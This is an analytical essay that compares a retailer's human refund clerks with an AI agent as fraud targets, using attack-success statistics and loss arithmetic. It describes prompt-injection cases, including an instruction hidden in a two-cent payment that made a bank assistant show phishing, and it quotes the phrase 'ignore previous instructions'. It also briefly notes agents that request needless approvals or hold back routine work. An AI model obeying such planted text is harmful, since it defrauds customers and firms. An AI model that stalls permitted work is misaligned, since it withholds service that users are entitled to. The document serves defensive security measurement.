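Checks after the mistake can recover a lot of money. The FBI tries to freeze stolen funds when victims report a transfer quickly. In 2025 it tried this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money. In one case, a city government office in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen that account over an earlier fraud, and it alerted the city's bank, which recalled the transfer. The wider process stopped a payment that staff had been deceived into sending. The 58% figure covers only the small group of cases that the FBI acted on, so a typical victim can expect to recover less.

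Unreported crime causes an error in the other direction. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times what victims reported to the FBI. Verizon likewise says a "culture of secrecy" often keeps it from learning the details of breaches.

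Refund fraud can go unreported because a false claim that succeeds looks like an honest one. The company's records therefore contain only the fraud that someone later noticed. If the company examines its new AI agent more closely than it examined the clerks, it will find more fraud and may wrongly conclude that the agent is less secure. It should use the same method to audit random samples of claims approved by the clerks and by the agent.

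### The desk as written, as run and as it could be

Even with good measurements, the company has to decide which version of the clerks' desk to compare with the agent. It could use the process as written in the manual or as clerks actually run it, including the Monday mornings when they approve small claims at a glance. It could also use an improved version of the desk that would cost the same to run.

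The hospital's written policy didn't match what its employees did, so an assessor who read only the policy would have overestimated how well trained they were. The policy required all employees to take the security course every year, but on average 83.7% were up to date. When employees clicked on a test email and saw the training page, they completed the training 24% of the time.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In an invented example, an AI agent pays 40 of every 1,000 false claims, and the clerks, as they actually work, pay 60. The clerks would pay 20 if they followed the manual on every claim, and 30 if they had better tools at the same cost. The agent meets the parity standard when compared with the clerks' actual work, but fails it when compared with either alternative.

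The desk as run is the natural choice for the parity standard, because that is the process the company is replacing. If the company used the manual instead, it would reject an agent for failing to match security that customers never had. But the company must also judge the agent as it will really run. If a supervisor is supposed to review every large refund the agent proposes, but in practice approves 300 an hour without reading them, the company should measure the security of the agent's desk with the supervisor working that way.

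The improved desk is relevant to a different decision, how to spend the money. If the company could cut the clerks' losses to 30 for the price of the agent, installing the agent would buy less security than spending the same money on the clerks. Some improvements are cheap. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the hospital researchers expect a better return from two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and from password managers that work only on the correct website. Both could make it harder for an attacker to take over a clerk's account, though neither would stop a customer from lying about a broken lamp. The improved desk's losses are only a forecast until someone tries the changes, so the company would do well to test them on a few clerks first.

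AI can also improve the existing process. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs between $3 and $9. In their test, the best model flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would pass that test without an error about one time in 20. If the screening works, the retailer could keep the clerks and give them a model that flags suspicious claims.

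## How do attacks on an AI system differ from attacks on a person?

A fraudster who wants $100 from the refund desk can tell the same lie to a clerk or to an AI agent. The attacks differ mostly in what the fraudster can do before and after telling the lie, and in who might have a reason to help. Some of these differences make the agent's desk easier to attack, and others make it harder.

### Practising before the attack

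A fraudster can't practise on a copy of a clerk, but if the desk runs on a commercial model, they can open an account with the same vendor and try out stories where the retailer can't see them. Someone who steals the model has even more freedom. Comiter's Belfer Center paper describes how an adversary could work backwards from a stolen model to the inputs that fool it. The adversary might then save the attack until a lot is at stake, so the owner would see no warning before the first serious loss.

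An attacker can practise on a model that differs from the target. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of this. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding tasks against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new one, with 200 attempts per task. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 tasks. When Anthropic added detectors that scan incoming text for planted instructions, the figures fell to 2.05% and 18 tasks. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same tasks used in the test, an advantage few real attackers have because they don't know the retailer's instructions or software.

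Practising on a weaker model from another developer helps an attacker much less. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks used on Qwen3 VL 235B, which anyone can download, and reran them on Claude Opus 4.5, where none worked.

Attempts can also be very cheap. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe an attack that cost €0.02. They work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, and were testing the assistant in an online bank's app. The attacker sends a customer two cents and writes an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asks about recent transactions, the assistant reads the instruction and delivers a phishing message inside the bank's own app.

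Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances, though by less than they would if each attempt were independent. The technology news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen without safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached 79% after eight. The difference is probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

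AI has made attempted attacks on people cheap too. Clerks who receive 200 strange messages from one customer will start talking about it, whereas an agent may treat each message as new unless other software counts them. The low cost of an attempt favours neither the clerks nor the agent by much, but attackers can practise on a copy of the agent, which gives the clerks a clear advantage.

### Using the same trick again

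Con artists reuse their scripts, as the caller who posed as a police officer did with fast-food managers. A script for a language model can work even more widely. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

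Most attacks are less versatile. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a report on an earlier competition (2025), found that most were tailored to one task and one model, while a significant minority worked elsewhere with minimal changes. An attack may also fail when repeated on the same model, because models' answers vary from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

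A clerk who has paid out on a false story may recognise it next time and warn the person at the next desk. A model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless the company supplies it. This favours the clerks, but only slightly, since training after a click barely helped the hospital's employees.

### Fifty clerks or one model

Suppose a con works on each of the 50 clerks 2% of the time, independently of the others. A fraudster who tries it on all of them will fool one on average. The chance of fooling at least one is 64%, the chance of fooling five or more is about 0.3%, and the chance of fooling all 50 is about 1 in 10⁸⁵.

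Now suppose one model serves all 50 desks, and the con has a 2% chance of working on it. The average number of desks fooled is still one, but there is now a 98% chance that no desk pays and a 2% chance that all 50 do. This is a correlated failure, in which the same attack defeats many copies because they share a weakness. A fraudster who fools one clerk also learns little about the next, while one who fools the model once has reason to expect that the other 49 desks will pay too.

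Real desks fall between these extremes. If a con works on the model only half the time, it will succeed at about 25 of the 50 desks. Clerks aren't fully independent either, because they share a manual, a manager and a training course. A well-chosen lie can also fool many people at once, as the hospital's test email about vacations did.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a June 2026 paper, measured the correlation between the errors of agents running on the same model. Across 50 forecasting questions, it was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, *N* agents with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 50 would be worth only about 1.5. The agents made these errors without being attacked, so the correlation under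 attack could be higher or lower.

The result also depends on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on the researcher's choice of baseline, models and questions. For example, the clerks and the agent will all accept a perfectly forged receipt, but their agreement doesn't show that they share a flaw.

### Shared or separate models

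Companies can reduce correlated failure by using different models, but each model may be less well protected. Comiter's Belfer Center paper compares two arrangements. If each company builds its own system, an attack on one may not work on the others, and a stolen dataset exposes only its owner, but the companies can't pool money and expertise for defence. If they all rent a system from one specialist, that firm can afford to protect it better, but a successful attack works against every customer.

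Suppose 50 retailers are choosing between separate agents, each with a 4% chance of falling for a certain con, and a shared agent with a 1% chance. On average, the con would work at two retailers with separate agents and 0.5 with the shared agent, but the shared agent creates a 1% chance that all 50 lose money together. Each retailer would sensibly choose the shared agent. An insurer that covers all 50 might prefer the separate ones, because it could survive two claims in a month but not 50.

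Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm across a field "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning monoculture by a quick analogy with farming. They doubt, for instance, that it makes people more likely to be refused every job or loan. Their paper concerns decisions about people such as job applicants and borrowers. The farming analogy fits better when someone is attacking the system, because an adaptive attacker searches for the shared weakness much as a pest evolves to exploit a common crop.

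Using models from different vendors also adds less variety than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, and reran them on the other models. The attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each one. A retailer that uses a second model to check the first one's refunds should therefore test both against the same attacks before treating them as independent.

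### Inputs that people can't see

In 1944 the Allies placed inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais to mislead German reconnaissance about where they would invade. In his Belfer Center paper, Comiter uses this episode to explain attacks on AI. German analysts recognised tanks by shape and markings, so the painted balloons fooled them. But a balloon had to look like a tank to fool a person, whereas an adversarial example can fool a model without looking odd to anyone.

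A supervisor who looks at the photographs and receipts in a false claim has some chance of spotting a lie aimed at a clerk, but may see nothing wrong with an image that someone altered for a model. The agent's own account may not reveal the attack either. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, and contestants still succeeded 8,648 times. The risk of hidden inputs counts in favour of the clerks' desk, although software can also find traces of forgery in a receipt that people would miss.

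### Fixing a known flaw

Programmers can usually fix an error in ordinary software by correcting the faulty line of code. Musser and colleagues explain that fixing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work, and that sometimes no fix is feasible. They expect some organisations to keep using systems with known weaknesses and to limit the damage in other ways.

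Developers can still block particular tricks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested attempts to make three Claude models produce harmful material. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Musser and colleagues write that some weaknesses disappear by accident when a company retrains its model on new data, which can ruin an attacker's preparation.

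The retailer can't retrain all its clerks overnight, but it can warn them about a particular con at the start of a shift. The clerks are easier to protect when a plain warning is enough, and the agent is easier to protect when a software rule can block the trick, but both remain vulnerable to new tricks.

### The drive-through argument

In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask the reader to imagine working at a drive-through restaurant. A customer orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse, but Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models comply with requests like this.

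According to an article on Schneier on Security, people have three layers of defence. Instinct makes them careful about actions that could go badly wrong or that they can't undo. Through social learning, they come to know whom to trust by remembering who has helped or cheated them. Training gives them procedures, approvals and a manager to call. They also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong.

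Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people". In their account, models don't weigh who is speaking as a worker would, and developers train them to give an answer and to please the user.

By late 2026 this argument was too sweeping for the most resistant models. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks that people had written in competitions and that had worked on several models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The argument remains stronger for many other models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Fable 5.1's low rates were also measured on known attacks, and the attacker that practised on earlier Claude models did far better.

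The claim that a model "will just make the call" without asking a manager is more outdated. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* included advice for developers whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. A retailer's agent may therefore stop to ask, perhaps too often. Asking helps with strange claims, but a good hidden instruction makes a payment look routine, so the agent may not ask. Needless questions also encourage a busy supervisor to approve everything.

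These changes partly fit what Schneier and Raghavan wrote. They called overconfidence a training choice and the missing reflex an engineering deficiency, and developers can work on both. But they thought resisting prompt injection would require fundamental advances. For now, they recommended training a drive-through agent only on ordering food and having it pass everything else to a manager. The system around the model would then provide much of the third layer, procedure.

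People's defences also fail. The managers who obeyed the fake police officer had instincts, experience and training, and most could have hung up and called someone. The argument in favour of the clerks still holds when a request is absurd, but it is much weaker when the request resembles normal work.

### Bribes, threats and tiredness

The retailer's clerks have weaknesses that a model lacks. Criminals paid support staff to copy Coinbase's customer data, but a model cannot spend a bribe. An underpaid clerk who resents the company may also stop caring whether claims are true.

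After an agent replaces the clerks, a criminal can still try to bribe the people who maintain it, including the engineers, the employees who write its instructions and the contractors who label its training data. The Belfer Center paper warns that military AI projects may depend on many non-expert labellers or outside firms, which makes the data harder to protect. The company has fewer such people to watch than it had clerks, but each can do more damage, because a bribed engineer might change the rules at all 50 desks, while a bribed clerk can approve false claims at only one.

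A threat can work on a model, but it may not last as long as a threat against a person. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, contestants often promised the model a reward or threatened it with a penalty such as termination. This approach succeeded 4.0% of the time, the third-highest rate among 27 strategies. The threat has to be in the text the model is reading, so it ends with the conversation if the company keeps no memory of it. By contrast, a criminal who knows where a clerk lives can make the clerk approve false claims for months.

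Fatigue more clearly affects people than AI systems. The US National Institute of Justice, which Comiter quotes, lists it as a source of error when people review large amounts of video, and notes that machines do not tire. A model's parameters are the same for the 900th claim of the day as for the first. Very long conversations can cause a similar problem, since models also make mistakes when the context is overwhelming, according to Schneier on Security. The company can avoid much of this by starting a new conversation for each claim, which is easier than keeping a clerk rested.

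### Testing, updating and keeping records

A company can test its AI system by attacking a copy of it, just as a fraudster can practise on a copy. Gray Swan's 200 attempts on each of 40 tasks add up to 8,000 attacks on one model. No one could test a clerk this way, because the clerk would soon notice and behave differently.

The company can also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. Some chatbots would email customers a transcript, and he found that he could use this feature to send a phishing email to someone else from the company's own address.

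Once the company has a fix, it can update every desk the same day, but an update can spread a new weakness just as quickly. In the coding test that Anthropic reports, the automated attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Switching from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 would have made this particular attack about 30 times as likely to succeed, so a company needs to repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

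The agent also has the advantage of better records. The company can store every message the agent reads and every payment it makes, whereas a clerk's phone call may leave only a short note. After discovering a trick, the company can search the logs for earlier uses and estimate what it lost. The logs are less useful for stopping an attack in progress. Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so the company would need software to search them.

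### Who has something to lose

A clerk who knowingly approves false claims risks dismissal and perhaps prison. Suppose the clerk would lose $20,000 in wages if caught, and audits catch one dishonest clerk in ten. The expected loss is $2,000, so a $500 bribe is a bad deal even for someone with no scruples. A model has no wages or liberty to lose, and the company can't deter it by threatening to switch it off.

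The threat of punishment does little to stop a clerk from acting on a lie they believe. It can even help an attacker who poses as a manager and exploits the clerk's fear of getting into trouble. Outside attackers risk punishment whether they target a clerk or an AI system. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues summarised in 2023 saw no need yet to change anti-hacking laws specifically to cover attacks on AI.

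With no employee to hold responsible, the company that deploys the agent becomes responsible. It chooses the model, sets the refund limit and decides which checks to keep, but it has a strong reason to choose well only if it bears the losses from its mistakes. The retailer bears the loss when a fraudster takes $100 from it. But if an attacker gets customers' addresses from the agent and uses them in another scam, the customers may bear most of the loss, and the retailer may never find out.

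When a consumer's own AI agent makes a financial mistake, the rules on who pays are unsettled. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". A retailer that rents its model can try to get a contract that makes the vendor share its losses. Such a contract is worth least in a correlated failure, when every other retailer using the model may claim from the same vendor in the same week.

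## How can the two be measured on one scale?

The retailer can't set its clerks' score on a phishing test beside an agent's score in a hacking competition, because the attackers in the two tests wanted different things and had different means. It has to run its own comparison in five steps:

1. Fix what the attacker wants, for example a refund on goods that arrived intact.
2. Write one threat model for both desks, with the same outsider, the same $200 and the same weekend.
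3. Let the attacker spend that budget against each desk in whatever way works best there.
4. Record how often the attacker gets the refund, what each success cost them and how much they took.
5. Convert the results into money lost, using the number of attempts that each desk can expect.

Money suits a refund desk. A hospital might count exposed patient records instead, and the steps would stay the same.

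### What counts as a success

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must be meant to measure the same thing, and each must measure it accurately. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The paper likens comparing these two rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

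The accuracy of a measured success rate depends on who or what judges whether an attack worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a second model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

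Fraud against a refund desk has a clearer sign of success, which is whether money left the company's account. If an agent tells a fraudster "your refund is approved" but the payment software then blocks the transfer, the company has lost no money.

Scoring errors distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low. If a scorer counts a share *t* of the successful attacks and a share *f* of the failed ones as successes, the measured rate will be *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 1%, a desk with a true rate of 2% would score 2.8% and one with a true rate of 0.2% would score 1.2%, so a tenfold difference would look little more than twofold.

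### Equal effort

The attacker should have the same money and time against the AI agent as against the clerk it would replace, but should be free to attack each differently. White text hidden on a receipt can hijack an agent but won't affect a clerk, and a friendly phone manner is useless against an agent that only reads. Sending both the same 100 messages shows only how they handle those messages, and the result will favour whichever one the messages weren't written to attack.

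The attacker should put equal effort into attacking the agent and the clerk, but have only the access to each that a real fraudster would have. Since fraudsters can practise on a rented copy of the model but not on a clerk, the tester should let the attacker spend part of the $200 on practice. Forbidding practice would remove one of the differences the comparison is supposed to measure. Likewise, the attacker shouldn't get the agent's private instructions if an outsider couldn't obtain them.

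Which system looks safer can depend on the attacker's skill. According to Anthropic's September 2026 safety report, Gray Swan built a stronger version of its automated attacker and reran the 40 coding tasks. The older attacker had succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger one succeeded in 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1, which reversed the ranking. A comparison made with one weak attacker may therefore not hold for a stronger one, though these figures don't predict real attacks because the stronger attacker's training included the test tasks.

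The number of tries can have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Against one model, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 answers and the story was allowed one. Rewriting trailed by 50 points when each was allowed five, although this change also altered how the rewriting method searched.

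The attacker's budget should also include tools. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that on Crucible, a collection of AI hacking challenges, automated attackers succeeded in 69.5% of cases and people working by hand in 47.6%. Only 3% to 5% of users used any automation, and they may have been more skilled, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. Still, a retailer that tests its agent only with people typing into a chat window is probably using weaker attackers than the agent will face.

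The comparison also depends on the unit of effort. Nasr and colleagues found that people, taken together, needed fewer queries than an automated search. The best participant used as few as 50, while the search needed 800 to reach a 69% success rate. By query count, people look like the stronger attackers, but 800 automated queries may cost less than hiring an expert for an afternoon. Money and hours are better units because they are what real attackers have to spend.

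Comparing the two at a single attacker budget is rarely enough. If the agent does better than the process it replaces against an attacker with $200 but worse against one with $20,000, the company should report both results and then consider which attacker its refunds are likely to attract.

### Four measures

The test results can produce four different figures, each of which leaves something out.

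| Measure | How to calculate it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successes divided by attempts | How many attempts will come, and the size of each loss |
| Cost of a successful attack | Attacker's spending divided by successes | What the company loses, and how cheaply others can copy the attack |
| Expected yearly loss | Attempts × success rate × loss per success | Rare disasters |
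| Worst plausible loss | The largest loss from one attack that the company can't rule out | How likely that loss is |

Most tests report the success rate, which is the least useful figure on its own. The retailer needs at least the last two, because the desk with the smaller yearly loss may still be the one that could bankrupt the company.

### A year at the refund desk

Suppose the clerks receive 1,000 false claims a year and pay 2% of them, at an average cost to the company of $200 each. That average includes larger claims that a supervisor approved. The agent pays 0.2% of false claims, at the same average cost. (All the refund-desk figures here are invented.)

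| Desk | False claims a year | Success rate | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 1,000 | 2% | $4,000 |
| Agent | 1,000 | 0.2% | $400 |
| Agent | 10,000 | 0.2% | $4,000 |
| Agent | 100,000 | 0.2% | $40,000 |

In every row, an attempt to fool the agent is a tenth as likely to succeed as an attempt to fool the clerks. But the agent loses as much as the clerks did once attempts rise tenfold, and ten times as much at 100,000 attempts. In general, the agent loses less than the clerks did as long as attempts grow by a smaller factor than the success rate falls.

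The multiplication is accurate only if the success rate stays the same as attempts increase. The rate stayed roughly constant in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where successful attacks on each model rose about in proportion to attempts. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, points out that with millions of interactions a day, even a low success rate produces a steady stream of failures.

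The number of attempts is the hardest part to forecast. It might rise because the agent answers at night, never keeps callers waiting and doesn't make them feel embarrassed about lying. It might fall if fraudsters find that they rarely succeed.

The company should count only the increase in false claims that the agent causes. If criminals start writing false claims with software, they can send them to clerks too. If attempts reached 10,000 whether clerks or the agent handled claims, the clerks would lose $40,000 and the agent $4,000, so the agent would keep its full advantage. Comparing this year's agent with last year's clerks would wrongly attribute a change in crime to the agent. To separate the two effects, the company can check whether false claims also rise at similar retailers that still use people.

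### One attacker who keeps trying

Yearly loss combines the losses from all attackers. A single persistent attacker who makes *k* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of working, has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 64% for 50 attempts against the clerks at 2% each, and 86% for 1,000 attempts against the agent at 0.2% each. If 50 phone calls cost as much as 1,000 messages, a fraudster therefore has better odds against the agent, even though each message is much less likely to work than each call.

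Real attempts are often not independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100, which is too high.

A much weaker model behaved more as the formula predicts. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters followed about half of all planted instructions. At least one of ten varied attempts succeeded 99.6% of the time. The rate fell to 93.6% when the same text was sent ten times, because some texts failed repeatedly. The study estimated that adding a warning to the model's instructions reduced success from 51% to 45% for a single attempt, but only from 99.8% to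 99.5% over ten. A defence can therefore lower the published success rate while barely slowing down an attacker who keeps trying.

Clerks' answers aren't independent either, because clerks grow suspicious and talk to each other. The tester should therefore let the attacker try repeatedly at both desks and record the results after 1, 10 and 50 attempts, instead of calculating the later figures from the first.

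The company can also limit *k*. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software. It suggests that a system stop accepting inputs after several bad ones. If the retailer closes an account after five refused claims, a fraudster with a 0.2% chance per claim has about a 1% chance per account, and will need around 100 accounts for each success.

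### When the same trick works again

So far each success has been a single payout. But a fraudster who finds a story that works will use it again and may sell it to others. Anthropic's September report notes that one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. The yearly loss therefore needs another factor, which is the average number of times a working trick pays before the company notices and blocks it:

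yearly loss = new tricks tried × success rate × loss per success × uses before discovery

Suppose a trick that fools one clerk works twice on average before the clerks talk to each other about it, while a trick that fools the agent works 50 times before anyone looks at the logs.

| Desk | New tricks tried | Success rate | Loss per success | Uses before discovery | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
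| Clerks | 1,000 | 2% | $200 | 2 | $8,000 |
| Agent | 1,000 | 0.2% | $200 | 50 | $20,000 |
| Agent, faster detection | 1,000 | 0.2% | $200 | 5 | $2,000 |
| Agent, $20 cap | 1,000 | 0.2% | $20 | 50 | $2,000 |

The agent now loses more than the clerks even though the number of new tricks hasn't changed. Either finding tricks after five uses or capping refunds at $20 would bring its losses back below theirs, though neither makes the model harder to fool. The table omits that, under the cap, honest customers with a $90 lamp will have to wait for a person, and the company must also count whatever that person loses to fraud.

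The number of times fraudsters can use a trick depends on how quickly they act and how often the company checks. If a group files one claim every ten minutes and the company reviews its refunds once a day, a trick can work 144 times. An hourly automatic check would reduce that to six. The company can measure how long detection takes by trying a test trick at each desk and timing how long it takes someone to notice. Few published tests of models measure detection time, since most end when the attack succeeds.

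### What the attack costs the attacker

Security engineers have long measured a defence by how much effort it takes to defeat. Evtimov and colleagues trace the idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it the "work factor". Since perfect security is usually impossible, the defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Evtimov and colleagues want a small effort by the defender to require a disproportionately large one from the attacker, and they advise weighing what an attacker stands to gain against the resources the attack requires.

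The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If a fraudster takes ten minutes to write a false claim by hand and values that time at $3, a success costs $150 against the clerks and $1,500 against the agent. If a successful claim pays $200, a rational fraudster attacks only the clerks.

Automation changes this by cutting the cost of each attempt to about four cents, the amount Heiding and colleagues' system spent on each tailored email. At that price, each success against the agent costs the fraudster $20 and makes $180, so the fraudster has an incentive to send 100,000 claims. The fraudster's success rate against the agent is still 0.2%, so a test that reported only the rate would not show the change.

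Economists would also object to treating the number of attempts as fixed when calculating the yearly loss, because attempts depend on profit, which depends on the success rate and the size of the refund. With 100,000 false claims, a $20 cap on refunds cuts the loss from $40,000 to $4,000. It also leaves no profit for a fraudster who spends $20 per success, so most of those claims might never be made. A higher cap would attract people who had not bothered before.

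Cost per success also has weaknesses. Someone may spend months developing an attack and then publish it, so that others can use it for almost nothing. Attackers may also want something other than refunds. A rival retailer trying to embarrass the company might be willing to pay $1,500, and a thief who extracts a customer's address may gain $5 and cause $5,000 of harm. The measure is most useful for ordinary fraud, where the attacker's gain and the company's loss are about the same.

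### The worst plausible loss

Two desks can have the same expected loss but very different worst years. A desk that loses $4,000 every year has the same expected yearly loss as one with a 1% chance each year of losing $400,000. A small company can treat $4,000 a year as a routine expense, but losing $400,000 could close it.

To estimate the worst case for the clerks, suppose a dishonest clerk approves five false claims at the $100 limit every working day for six months, or about 625 claims totaling $62,500. For the agent, suppose someone finds a working trick on Friday evening and files one claim a minute until staff return 60 hours later. At $200 each, those 3,600 claims total $720,000. The clerks could never lose that much in a weekend, because they go home and can read only so many claims an hour. Their slowness limits losses, although no one designed it as a security measure.

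If the company thinks there is a 1% chance of such a weekend in any year, the weekend adds $7,200 to the agent's expected yearly loss. This is 18 times the $400 from everyday fraud at 1,000 attempts, and it makes the agent the more expensive of the two. A rule that pauses all refunds after $10,000 until a person has reviewed them would cut the loss from the worst weekend to $10,000 and the amount it adds to the expected yearly loss to $100.

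People can disagree about what is "plausible", and a manager who wants the agent approved may dismiss the bad weekend as implausible. The company can reduce such disagreement by writing down how many claims per minute the software accepts, how many hours pass before someone looks, and the most the software can pay out in that time. The company can check all three without predicting how clever the attackers will be.

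### What a clean test can prove

Even if a tester attacks the agent *n* times and every attack fails, the true success rate might be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 trials with no successes. If one attack succeeds, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs nearly 2,400 trials to reach the same conclusion.

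The number of trials the company needs depends on how many fraud attempts it expects. If the agent attracts no extra fraud, at most 2% of attempts can succeed without its yearly loss exceeding the clerks', and showing this takes about 150 trials in which no attempt succeeds. If attempts may rise tenfold, the success rate has to stay below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 such trials to show. A hundredfold rise would require about 15,000. The clerks' own rate is also uncertain: if 20 of 1,000 test claims get past them, their true rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

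The bound holds only if the trials are independent, but tests often repeat a small number of situations. In Anthropic's September test of agents using a web browser, Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards faced ten attempts in each of 110 situations, and none succeeded. Treating these as 1,100 independent trials gives a bound of 0.27%. But when Anthropic removed the safeguards, all 29 successes occurred in ten situations, which suggests that the outcome depends largely on the situation. If it depends entirely on the situation, the test contains only 110 independent trials, and the bound is 2.7%.

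A bound also applies only to the part of the system that the trials reached. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and no attack on those succeeded, which would give a bound of about 0.1%. The 56.87% success rate came entirely from requests that safety filters had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that tested only the newer model would not have measured the system its customers use. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, but when the model operated a computer through the screen, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards.

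The most serious problem is that the trials should be a random sample of future attacks, but testers can draw only from attacks that already exist. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six email agents on phishing emails from public collections. The agents detected every email and obeyed none of them. The researchers then used software that composed new phishing emails and revised its method according to how each agent responded. Four of the six agents did much worse. On a scale of susceptibility from 0 to 1, the agent running on Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 with the first synthetic emails to 0.95 with the adapted ones, while the agents on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed. Testing with more of the old emails would not have revealed which four were weak.

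One detector that Nasr and colleagues tested stopped every prompt injection on a fixed list, but an adaptive search beat it 81% of the time. Updating the list of attacks can also change the result. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers who had 15 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time in a test with 1,130 attacks. In September, the rate for the same model was 4.8%, with 1,804 attacks and extra filters switched on.

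The company should therefore state what its bound covers. With 1,500 trials, it can say "below 0.2% against claims like those our fraud team has seen." To say anything about new attacks, it needs to test against an adaptive attacker with a stated budget, and the result is a rate for that attacker rather than an upper bound for all attackers.

### Why accident statistics don't carry over

The same arithmetic works better for road safety. If an automated shuttle completes many thousands of ordinary trips without a collision, its operator can use the record to forecast the next thousand, provided the routes and weather stay similar. Ice forms regardless of where the shuttle brakes badly, and a skid at one bend doesn't make more ice form there. This is why the French GAME rule can accept a reference system with a good record over two years.

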